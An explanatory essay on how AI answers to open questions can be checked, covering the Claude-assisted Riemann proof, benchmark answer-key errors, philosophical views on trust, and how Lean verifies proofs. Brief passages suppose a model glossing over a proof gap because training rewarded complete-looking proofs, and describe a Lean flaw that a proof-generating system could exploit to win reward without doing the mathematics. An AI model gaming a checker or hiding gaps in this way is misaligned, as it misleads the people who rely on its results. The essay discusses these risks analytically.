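# Can AI Be Trusted on Questions Whose Answers Nobody Knows?

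## Why answers at the edge of knowledge are hard to check

A frontier question is one whose answer nobody yet knows, such as whether an unproved mathematical conjecture is true or what causes a disease that medicine cannot yet explain. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now offer answers to some of these questions. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. The most famous case so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced" him near the end, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

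Anyone who receives an AI's answer to a frontier question has to decide whether to rely on it by publishing it, building on it, or spending money because of it. They can't ask someone who already knows the answer, as they could with an ordinary question, so the decision has to rest on some check. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, whether people, software, another AI model or an experiment carries it out.

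The definition excludes many questions that are merely unanswered. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million questions, applied rules about views, votes and age to leave 33,916, used language models to cut these to 7,685, and had human reviewers choose the final set. Many of the mathematical questions call for a proof that nobody has posted, but some of the science-fiction questions ask for the title of a half-remembered book, which the book's author could supply at once. Nie and colleagues also concede that somebody may have solved any given question elsewhere. It therefore takes some work to establish that a question is at the edge of knowledge, even before anyone checks an answer to it.

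### Four things that may need checking

"Is the answer right?" bundles together several questions, and the Riemann proof pulls them apart fairly well.

One thing to check is whether the reasoning holds at every step. Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, so that software could do this. A second thing to check is whether the answer addresses the question people asked. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to confirm that it is the theorem mathematicians have in mind, because a correct proof of a slightly different one would be no use. This is why the two Lean organisations that examined the release certified, as Mint reported, "both the statement and the proof". Alpöge also claimed a wider result, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. The certificate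 does not verify that claim, since it concerned only the classical hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

It is also hard to check whether an answer is new. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research-level problems for AI systems, gave ten problems to four systems in its second round in June 2026. The systems were good at finding obscure references but often failed to credit them. "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism," Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Scientific American, in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. An old result is as good as a new one for somebody who only needs the answer, but the difference matters much more to somebody who wants to know what the system can do next. A system that found its answer in a forgotten paper has shown little about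 how it will do when there's no paper to find.

Last, people may not understand the answer. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, welcomed the Riemann proof but said that no human yet fully understands it, International Business Times reported. Alpöge said he was publishing a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said its rules date from "a pre-AI era".

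### Marking against a key

Developers and researchers normally measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers that somebody has already established as correct. A system's score is the share of its answers that match. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The system can reason at length and run code before submitting a small program that returns its answer, often a single whole number. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero.

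Checking an answer against a key is quick, cheap and the same for every system, but someone must first have worked out the correct answer. Nobody has done that for a frontier question. Nie and colleagues therefore built what they call validators, language models that examine a candidate answer without a key. They use validators only to rule out false answers, do not treat a pass as proof that an answer is correct, and say that validators are often wrong.

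So much of the checking falls to people, and few are qualified to do it. Some areas of mathematics have fewer than a dozen researchers, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, turned to the community that translates mathematics into computer-checkable code because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for his proof. They confirmed it after half a year. First Proof had the money to pay expert graders and bring them together at Harvard for two days, to do work that takes half a year or more for a typical proof. The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and looked easy to fix. Some answers were borderline, so even with only ten problems and willing specialists in one place, the best system's score was "six or seven" out of ten.

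The number of specialists is also not keeping up with the output. Epoch AI's *AI in math* counted how many mathematics preprints, papers posted before peer review, acknowledged using AI. The share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may come from authors now disclosing AI use they would previously have left out. But the First Proof systems produced large amounts of worthless text along with their good proofs, which someone also has to read.

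Experts who do find the time may disagree. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised. It puts the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and at about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If a single dissenter is enough to count as disagreement, the figure rises to 25%. The people who wrote these questions believed they knew the answers, and it would be surprising if experts agreed more often on questions whose answers nobody knows.

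Feedback at the frontier is also slow. Benchmark answers can be scored almost at once. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Clay institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it will consider a prize. Mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and all of these would become established theorems once a proof was accepted. If that proof were wrong, researchers would build on those theorems for years, and the mistake might surface, if at all, in work several steps removed from its source. Wrong rejections are probably even harder to catch, because if a bad argument convinces a field that an approach is hopeless, people abandon it and no later result contradicts them.

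### Keys that were wrong all along

Answers become hard to check some way before the answer keys run out, because the keys become unreliable.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. After human review, it released a second version on 12 June with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. That total doesn't separate wrong reference answers from faulty questions, but it is still remarkably high for a set that specialists had vetted. The errors probably got through because vetting takes so much work. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who wants to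 know whether the answer key is right has to redo most of that work.

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had much less time than that. According to Phan and colleagues, the organisers did not expect them to verify a question's written justification if this would take more than five minutes. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, later audited all 2,500 items. Outside experts judged each question, answer and justification. Several language models also attempted each question eight times to show where their answers differed from the answer key. Internal experts then made the final decision. The auditors passed 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not establish whether the remaining 689 were valid. Some of the repairs changed only the justification, which does not affect scores.

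One of the repaired items shows how such an error can arise. It concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model in which a draft model proposes the next piece of text and a target model accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that text, capped at 1. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model serves as both draft and target. The ratio is then exactly 1, so the target accepts everything. But the reference answer was "less than 1", so a system that reasoned correctly was marked wrong. The answer's author was thinking of the tiny numerical differences that arise when graphics chips do the same sum in two ways.

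Mistakes like this one distort scores considerably. On items where the auditors had changed the question or the answer, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from about 14% to 52%, and the other models gained between 30 and 40 points. Across the whole benchmark, models gained around 7 to 11 points. Calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, also improved, because many confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct. The size of these gains calls for some caution, since the auditors work for Alibaba, which develops some of the models they tested. Language models also helped to flag the suspect items and draft repairs, which may have shifted some answer keys towards the answers models tend to give, but that is unlikely to explain all of a 30-point gain.

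The audit also found that answers failed for different reasons in different subjects. Among the items that did not pass at the first stage, the reviewers judged 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they judged few answers wrong but could not tell whether roughly two thirds to three quarters were right.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as systems improve. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the errors matter little for a system that gets half the questions right. But a perfect system would score 95%, and every failure recorded against it would be an error in the key. Faulty keys also affect tests of the methods used to check answers to unsolved questions. Nie and colleagues needed questions with known answers to measure how often their validators for unsolved questions err. They used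 Humanity's Last Exam, and auditors later found hundreds of faults in its answer key.

### What an acceptance is worth

Even a check with known, reasonably low error rates can mislead at the edge of knowledge. Suppose a check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate is 10%. How much to trust an accepted answer also depends on the base rate, the share of the system's answers that were correct before any check.

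If the system answers 1,000 questions of a kind it handles well, with a base rate of 80%, then 800 answers are right and 200 are wrong. The check accepts 720 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so about 97% of the 740 accepted answers are right.

Now suppose the same system answers 1,000 much harder questions and gets 5% of them right. The same check accepts 45 of the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 45 of the 140 accepted answers, or about 32%, are right.

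In general, if b is the base rate, t the share of right answers that the check accepts and f the false acceptance rate, then

share of accepted answers that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by t/f, which is 9 in both cases. At a base rate of 80%, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1. At 5%, they rise from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19, which is still worse than a coin toss. For an accepted answer to have a 97% chance of being right at the lower base rate, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.13%, or one in every 760 wrong answers. Very few checks that depend on somebody's judgement come close to that rate.

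Rejections, by contrast, are more reliable when the questions are hard. Of the 260 rejected answers to the easy questions, 80 are right, compared with 5 of the 860 rejected answers to the hard ones. A mediocre check can therefore help with unsolved questions by ruling out wrong answers, which is how Nie and colleagues used their validators. Their best model passed validation on 15% of the unsolved questions. That figure alone is weak evidence of how many it solved, because a model that solved none would also pass on 15% if the validators accepted 15% of wrong answers. Human reviewers had to check the answers that passed, and they found that some were correct.

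Nobody knows in advance how often AI will answer frontier questions correctly, and the available hints differ widely. Nie and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 solved almost none of their 500 questions, while the best system in First Proof's second round solved six or seven of ten problems. The two tests used different problems and different systems, and neither figure can be applied to a new open question.

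Repeated attempts make the problem worse because each one gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted. Scientific American describes how companies and academics now have other language models check a first attempt and send the system back to try again. This helps when the checker is good. But suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and each attempt is independent. A system that is always wrong then has a 90% chance of getting an answer accepted within 22 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a checker that spots a mistake once will often spot it again, so reaching 90% could take many more attempts. Still, a reader who sees only the accepted answer would want to know how many attempts came before it.

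### Why the valuable answers tend to be the expensive ones to check

More valuable answers tend to be harder to check, mostly because questions with easily checked answers tend not to stay open for long. When answers are easy to test, people can try many candidates and keep whatever passes. The questions that survive decades of effort tend to be ones where assessing a single candidate takes months. Going well beyond what specialists know also makes a result valuable, but it means few specialists can say whether the result is wrong. Answers to exam questions, by contrast, are easy to mark but add nothing to what people know.

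It's only a tendency, though. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that no four positive fifth powers add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved this in 1966 with a counterexample: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. They needed a computer search to find those numbers, but anyone can check the sum by hand.

The Riemann proof is a stranger exception. It is one of the most prized results in mathematics, yet the Lean community certified it within a day. The check was quick because other people had already built the proof checker and a library of formal mathematics, and because Alpöge released the argument as code that the checker could process. Human referees might have needed years to check the same argument in ordinary prose. The effort needed to check an answer thus depends on its form as well as on the question, and a system's developers have some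 control over the form.

Several kinds of check can stand in for the missing key:

- A formal proof, which is a proof in a computer language such as Lean, allows software to test every logical step.
- Specialists can work through an argument until they understand it, which is slow but can also tell them why the answer holds.
- A system's past performance on questions with known answers gives some indication of how often it will be right on others.
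- An AI judge, a model that marks the output of another model, can read far more than people can and may help them to find flaws they would have missed.
- Experiments and predictions put an answer up against the world, where it can fail whatever anyone thinks of it.
- In parts of philosophy and ethics, where none of these settles very much, the considered approval of people may be the only check there is.

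## Five views on when to trust an AI system's answer

Few people who rely on an AI's answer will run any of these checks themselves. Most will hear that the answer passed a proof checker or a review by specialists, and will have to decide how much to trust it because of that. People faced much the same problem with human experts long before AI, and philosophers have written a lot about when it is reasonable to believe something because someone else says it.

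### Taking an expert's word

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He doubts he could ever get the evidence for relativity, because he did badly in freshman calculus, but he thinks it is rational to believe in it. He argues that if one person has good evidence for a claim, and a second person has good reason to think the first has it, then the second person has good reason to believe the claim, even without being able to follow the evidence.

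Hardwig also argues that laypeople who insist on thinking for themselves about everything will end up with worse beliefs. They can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is any good. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data alone took about 50 physicists perhaps 50 years of combined work, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things secondhand, or the group knows something that no individual in it does.

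But Hardwig requires that a chain of people taking each other's word end with someone who has the evidence. When an AI system has answered a frontier question, the chain may end instead with a formal proof that nobody has read, or with only the model's answer. Hardwig counts people as experts because they have inquired at length, whether or not their views are true, and an AI system that works on a problem for days might meet that description. But he also assumes that the inquiry is a good way of settling the question, which is in doubt when an AI system does the inquiring. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that philosophers have yet to close this gap. Existing accounts of scientific instruments deal with either the opacity of AI systems or the question of who is acting when people depend on machines, but not both.

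### What is left when the expert is a machine

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice who hears two experts disagree can decide which to believe. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Goldman was writing about human experts. On a frontier question, even the specialists are partly novices, and only signs of bias and track records remain fairly reliable.

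Goldman says an argument can help a novice in two ways. The novice may follow it and see that it holds, or may notice only that one speaker answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first speaker knows more. People can still follow a machine's argument if it is short and clear enough, but judging a machine by how well it handles objections is much riskier than judging a person that way. Goldman already warned that quick, smooth replies may just show good coaching, and language models can produce such replies to almost anything.

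Agreement is harder to come by, because no human expert already knows the answer. It has to come from people who have checked the answer or from other AI systems, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it is evidence that the answer is true. If a model asserts claims of a certain kind 60% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false, its assertion of one multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 60/20, or 3. If a second model has the same rates and errs independently, its agreement multiplies the odds by 3 again. But if the second model agrees with the first 80% of the time whether or not the first is right, its agreement multiplies the odds by 80/80, or 1, and so adds no evidence. Goldman compares this case to a guru whose followers repeat whatever he says.

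Two models trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between, since they will share some mistakes (correlated errors) but not others. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by 1.5.

Goldman points out that credentials are also a form of agreement, because established experts certify newcomers who have mastered what those experts consider basic. An AI system's closest equivalents are benchmark scores and reports from outside testers. These show how well the system answers questions that someone can already check, so they are effectively a track record and have the same limits.

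Signs of bias stay useful because a novice can spot them without knowing anything about the answer. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A company that announces its own model's discovery has a similar interest in favourable conclusions. The model may also be biased, even if it has no interests of its own. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that current systems pursue accuracy largely to satisfy an outside demand, such as a reward signal in training. Hardwig thought bias mattered less among peers, who can test a colleague's arguments and detect the bias. A system that works beyond what anyone knows may have no human peers who can test its arguments.

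Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check them because a question that only experts can answer now may later become one that anybody can answer. Most people can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A run of successes like this shows that the forecaster knows something, especially when each question has so many possible answers that a guess would almost never be right. AI systems can build up such a record, but it will only include questions whose answers are known, and some frontier questions may stay open for decades.

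### Relying on a result and trusting a system

Relying on a result requires reason to think that one answer is right, while trusting a system enough to accept its next answer without a fresh check requires reason to think the system is reliable. A mathematician might rely on the Riemann proof because the Lean community certified it, and still refuse to accept Claude's answer about the next conjecture without a check. Conversely, a system that is right 19 times out of 20 may deserve trust for many purposes, but nobody knows which answers are wrong, so there may not be enough reason to rely on a particular one.

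Some philosophers think it makes no sense to talk of trusting AI. As Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe this view in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, real trust needs someone who can act out of good will, so people can only rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people do treat AI systems as things they can trust, and cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The study shows only how people think, and Everett and colleagues are clear that a system can seem trustworthy without being so.

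The difference between competence and honesty matters more for deciding whether to accept an answer than the word "trust" does. A competent system tends to get things right, while an honest one reports what it has found, including its doubts and any gaps in the argument. Everett and colleagues similarly distinguish performance trust from moral trust, which covers sincerity, and point out that a system can be highly capable but deceptive. For example, a model might be very good at number theory and still gloss over a hole in a proof because its training rewarded proofs that looked complete.

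If people can check an AI system's answer, a wrong one mostly wastes their time. If they can't, they may have to rely mainly on the system's own account of how sure it is. Marchal and colleagues report that models tend to be overconfident, and that the reasoning they display can be a plausible justification for an answer they had already reached. A good track record is better evidence of competence than of honesty, since a dishonest system could behave well wherever people were able to catch it.

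### Trust the certificate

There are roughly five positions to take on all this, and a sensible person could hold different ones for different fields. The simplest is to ignore the author and check the product:

1. A mechanical procedure can check some answers, and a sound procedure accepts only correct ones.
2. The procedure looks at nothing except the answer, so it makes no difference who or what produced it.
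3. People can establish that the procedure is sound without trusting the system whose answers it checks.
4. Therefore people can rely on any answer that the procedure accepts, however unreliable its author.

Anyone can check Lander and Parkin's five fifth powers by doing the sum, without knowing how they found them. In principle, a formal proof can be checked the same way. If the check has a false acceptance rate of zero, every answer it accepts is right, even if the system is wrong 999 times in 1,000. We can then trust an accepted answer without judging the system's competence or honesty, so Goldman's five sources are unnecessary.

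This argument is very strong when its premises hold, but they hold only for some answers. Nobody has a procedure that accepts a theory of what causes a disease only if the theory is true. In mathematics, people still have to confirm that the formal statement (the theorem as written in code) is the right one. A certificate for one of the system's answers also gives no reason to trust its other answers.

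### Trust the track record

Astronomers trust a telescope's images of distant galaxies, which nobody can visit, because the telescope is accurate where they can check it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend a version of this reasoning for computer simulations and call it computational reliabilism. They build on process reliabilism, Goldman's older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not.

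In Durán and Formanek's version the reliable process is a computer simulation, and a person who believes its results has a justified belief without having followed the computation. Durán has since extended the idea to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI. For a frontier question, the argument would run:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.
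2. Tests on questions with known answers show that the system tends to answer correctly.
3. The frontier question is similar enough to the tested ones for this tendency to carry over.
4. Therefore people are justified in believing the system's answer to the frontier question.

Goldman's original theory doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists do in fact test their methods and want reasons for trusting them. They list four sources of such reasons:

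- Verification and validation test whether the program correctly implements the mathematical model behind it and whether its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis tests whether the same result appears in models built in different ways.
- A history of successes and failures shows how similar simulations have done.
- Expert knowledge can also count, although Durán and Formanek consider it a rather weak source by itself, since it can be idiosyncratic.

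A frontier question has no known answer to check the system's against, and different AI models may agree because they share a mistake. The case for trusting the answer therefore depends mostly on the history and on the third premise of the argument. Durán and Formanek admit another difficulty, which is that each method of establishing reliability must itself be reliable, and they leave open where this chain ends. The certificate view has the same problem, since a proof checker is also a program. However, the checker's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects each logical step, is small enough for people to inspect.

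Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of this but think the whole path from the software to somebody's belief has to be reliable, including the user, so it is a mistake to call the software reliable on its own. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". A newcomer may conclude that there is certainly a door, whereas somebody who knows the robot's limits will be more careful, so the same output can lead to a well-founded belief in one person and not in the other. They add that the reliability required depends on what is at stake, and that most users will have to rely on somebody else's certification. All of this seems right for AI at the frontier of knowledge, where an outsider may publish absurd answers that a specialist would immediately reject.

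### Trust only what people understand

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They needed a computer for part of the work, and acknowledged that its calculations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally accepted. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can check it from beginning to end. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's proof was not traditional, because it relied on the result of a well-designed experiment to fill a gap.

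Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called the more general problem epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. Durán and Formanek illustrate the difference with a program that only prints a greeting. Someone who knew the hardware well enough could account for every step, but no human could do this for most of the computations scientists now use.

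From these ideas one can build an argument for insisting on understanding:

1. An argument justifies belief in its conclusion only if somebody has gone through it and seen that it holds.
2. If an argument is too long or too strange for any person to go through, people have only a machine's report that it holds.
3. Such a report may be persuasive, but it can't show people why the answer is true, and it leaves them badly placed to notice that it answers the wrong question.
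4. Therefore people should not accept the answer until somebody understands the argument for it.

This fits Hardwig's condition that the chain of authority end with someone who has the evidence. The argument above applies only to answers whose supporting reasoning people cannot follow, whatever system produced them. Nobody can follow what goes on inside a large language model, but the model may still produce a one-page proof that any specialist can follow, and the argument gives no reason to reject that proof.

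Still, neither philosopher went this far. Tymoczko's claim was about what kind of proof it was, and he left open whether to count the theorem as proved. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* quotes a passage in which Humphreys concluded that computational science has to give up its insistence on transparency. Hardwig's particle physicists are also a problem for the view. If one person must understand everything, much of modern physics fails the test. If it is enough for each part to have somebody who understands it, defenders of the view have to explain why a machine can't take over some of the parts. Perhaps their best reply is that a physicist who doubts a colleague's number can ask the colleague, who can explain it.

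### Trust supervised judgement

Someone who can't judge an answer alone may be able to judge it with help. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to let people supervise AI work that would otherwise be beyond them. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The case for this approach goes roughly as follows:

1. People can often recognise a flaw when somebody points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.
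2. AI systems can look for flaws, split a long argument into short steps and explain each step.
3. With this help, people will accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, including on questions that specialists could not judge unaided.
4. Therefore the judgement of people with good AI help deserves reliance in cases where their unaided judgement would not.

In Goldman's terms, the helpers turn statements that only an expert could assess into ones a novice can assess. The method might work for medicine or economics as well as mathematics because, unlike proof checking, it doesn't require answers that somebody can write as code. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to set out the evidence behind a conclusion, show how they weighed conflicting evidence and state the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. This property, which they call falsifiability, would make the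 method easier by giving a human judge specific points to challenge.

Hardwig's layperson, however, can raise an objection but can't tell whether the expert's reply answers it. A second AI system might assess the reply for him, but then he needs a reason to believe that system. Supporters can respond that he doesn't need to trust either system as long as each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. This works only if each system can detect the other's mistakes and the judge can recognise them as mistakes.

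### Withhold trust where nothing can contradict the system

The most cautious view begins with what makes a check worth anything:

1. A check supports an answer only if it is more likely to accept the answer when it is right than when it is wrong.
2. On some questions, every available check either takes the system's word or is likely to make the same mistakes.
3. On those questions a wrong answer would pass as easily as a right one, so the fact that an answer passed adds nothing to the system's say-so.
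4. The system's say-so has no track record behind it there, because nobody has ever been able to mark its answers to questions of that kind.
5. Therefore people should withhold belief until something independent of the system could show that it is wrong.

The third premise applies Goldman's point about the guru's followers to machines. The check leaves the odds that the answer is right unchanged. But "independent" need not mean wholly separate. Goldman counts a scientist as independent if she hears a colleague's reasons, thinks of objections the colleague had missed and finds that the objections fail, because she might have caught an error.

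Marchal and colleagues suggest a more permissive view. They write that if AI systems come to know more than people in some field, evaluators will have to look less at whether the output is accurate and more at the quality of the process, including whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Someone who withholds trust could welcome testability but would point out that a wrong theory can be plausible and consistent.

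Withholding belief is a problem when a decision can't be delayed. A doctor whose patient is dying of an unexplained illness has to do something, and if she ignores the AI system, she will have to rely on her own guess. Hardwig argued that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. An untested system might similarly do better than an unaided doctor, but nobody would know whether it did. She can still use the answer as a lead without believing it, which may be a reasonable compromise if the treatment is cheap and harmless.

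### Where the views part

These positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. Someone who withholds trust can happily accept a formal proof, since the proof checker could have rejected it, and someone who insists on understanding may get there with AI help. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts:

- People who trust certificates expect that many of the answers worth having can take a form that software can check, and that the formal version will say what people meant.
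- Those who insist on understanding expect human readers to catch important mistakes that would pass a mechanical check.
- The case for track records depends on whether success on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them.
- Supporters of supervised judgement expect AI help to expose more errors than it hides, even when the helper and the author share some of their mistakes.
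- How much belief to withhold depends on how often an experiment or a failed prediction will expose a wrong answer before it does harm.
- In ethics and parts of philosophy, people disagree about whether careful human approval tracks anything beyond how persuasive an answer is.

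## Does a machine-checked proof settle the matter?

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* studied the proof for four years and were 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales decided that only a machine could end the remaining argument, so in January 2003 he announced a project to rewrite the proof in a form that software could check. He finished in August 2014.

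The case for trusting certificates depends on a procedure like machine-checking a proof. In mathematics, the tool for this is now usually Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013 while working at Microsoft. In the Superinteressante interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he recalls that the company used such tools to show that software had no bugs. He also says that when people write to the Fields medallist Terence Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check the proof in Lean first.

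### How Lean checks a proof

An author states the theorem formally and then supplies a proof. Lean treats the statement as a type, a description of a kind of object, and any object that fits the description counts as a proof. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, one of P and one of Q. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", the author writes a function, called a proof term, that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q as a pair and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel works out the type of the result, checks that it matches "Q and P", and accepts the function. If the author forgot to swap the two proofs, the types wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the function.

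Proof terms for serious theorems are far too long to write by hand. People and AI systems instead write short commands called tactics, which Lean expands into a proof term. One command can start a long automatic search. It doesn't matter how the search works, or even whether it has bugs, because the kernel checks only the finished term. Lecture notes from MIT therefore class everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as "untrusted search".

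A proof in Lean starts from definitions and axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Three axioms are standard. Propositional extensionality lets an author treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. The axiom of choice lets an author pick an object of some kind after proving that at least one exists. The third applies when a rule sorts objects into groups, and makes two groups equal if the rule links a member of one to a member of the other. Authors can add their own axioms, but this is risky. According to Lean's documentation, the software cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, and a false one makes it possible to prove any statement.

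An author can also write the word `sorry` in place of a proof. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces Lean with the theorem that 2 equals 2, followed by `sorry`. The same placeholder would also work for the theorem that 2 equals 3. It lets an author finish the rest of an argument first, and Lean gives a warning about it, but a reader could miss one warning in a project with thousands of files. The command `#print axioms` solves this problem by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, including any `sorry`.

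### A few lines that "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. Lean's language reference recommends the ticks for everyday use. According to a newer edition, they are meaningful only if the formal statement matches what people meant and the people who wrote the imported libraries are honest.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows how much depends on that honesty. It includes a screenshot with blue ticks beside a few lines of code, presented as a proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this theorem.

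The trick exploits a disagreement between two ways of running the same function, which cuts a piece out of a string of text. By the function's logical definition, a request for one character at an astronomically large position returns an empty string, because the text ends before that point. But the compiled version returned the whole original string. An author could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty, and prove by running the compiled code that it was not. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

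The kernel was not at fault. To use the compiled code, the author has to call the command `native_decide`, which makes Lean accept the compiled program's result without checking it. Lean records this as an extra axiom, so `#print axioms` lists four axioms for the fake proof instead of the usual three. Anyone who looks at the list can see that something is wrong. The Lean developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining discrepancy five days later.

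Trail of Bits found the flaw with the help of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, while testing a new method of reviewing code. That is a little worrying, because a proof checker's false acceptance rate depends on how hard a proof's author looks for holes. If developers train a system by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proof, finding a hole in Lean earns the same reward as doing the mathematics, and for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis it might be a lot easier.

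### The Riemann proof

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had thought about this before Alpöge's release. In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he recalls that he discovered Lean nine years ago, when he no longer trusted many human mathematicians on technical details. On 12 November 2026 he posted four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Xataka lists them: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

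Eight days later the questions had their hardest test so far, a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge published only code, because a written version would be unreadable. A machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He admitted in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", and said that the Lean code should settle any doubt. The review took about a day, though Hindustan Times had expected it to take weeks. On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the volunteer Lean and Mathlib communities, answered Buzzard's questions one by one. The organisation that develops Lean endorsed it. For much of the technical detail, it cited a log by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the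 Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Alpöge used a formal statement already in Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics, rather than writing his own. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it there. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any whole number n from 0 upwards, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The first exception excludes the long-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The second excludes s = 1, where zeta has no value in ordinary mathematics but Mathlib assigns one because Lean functions need a value everywhere.

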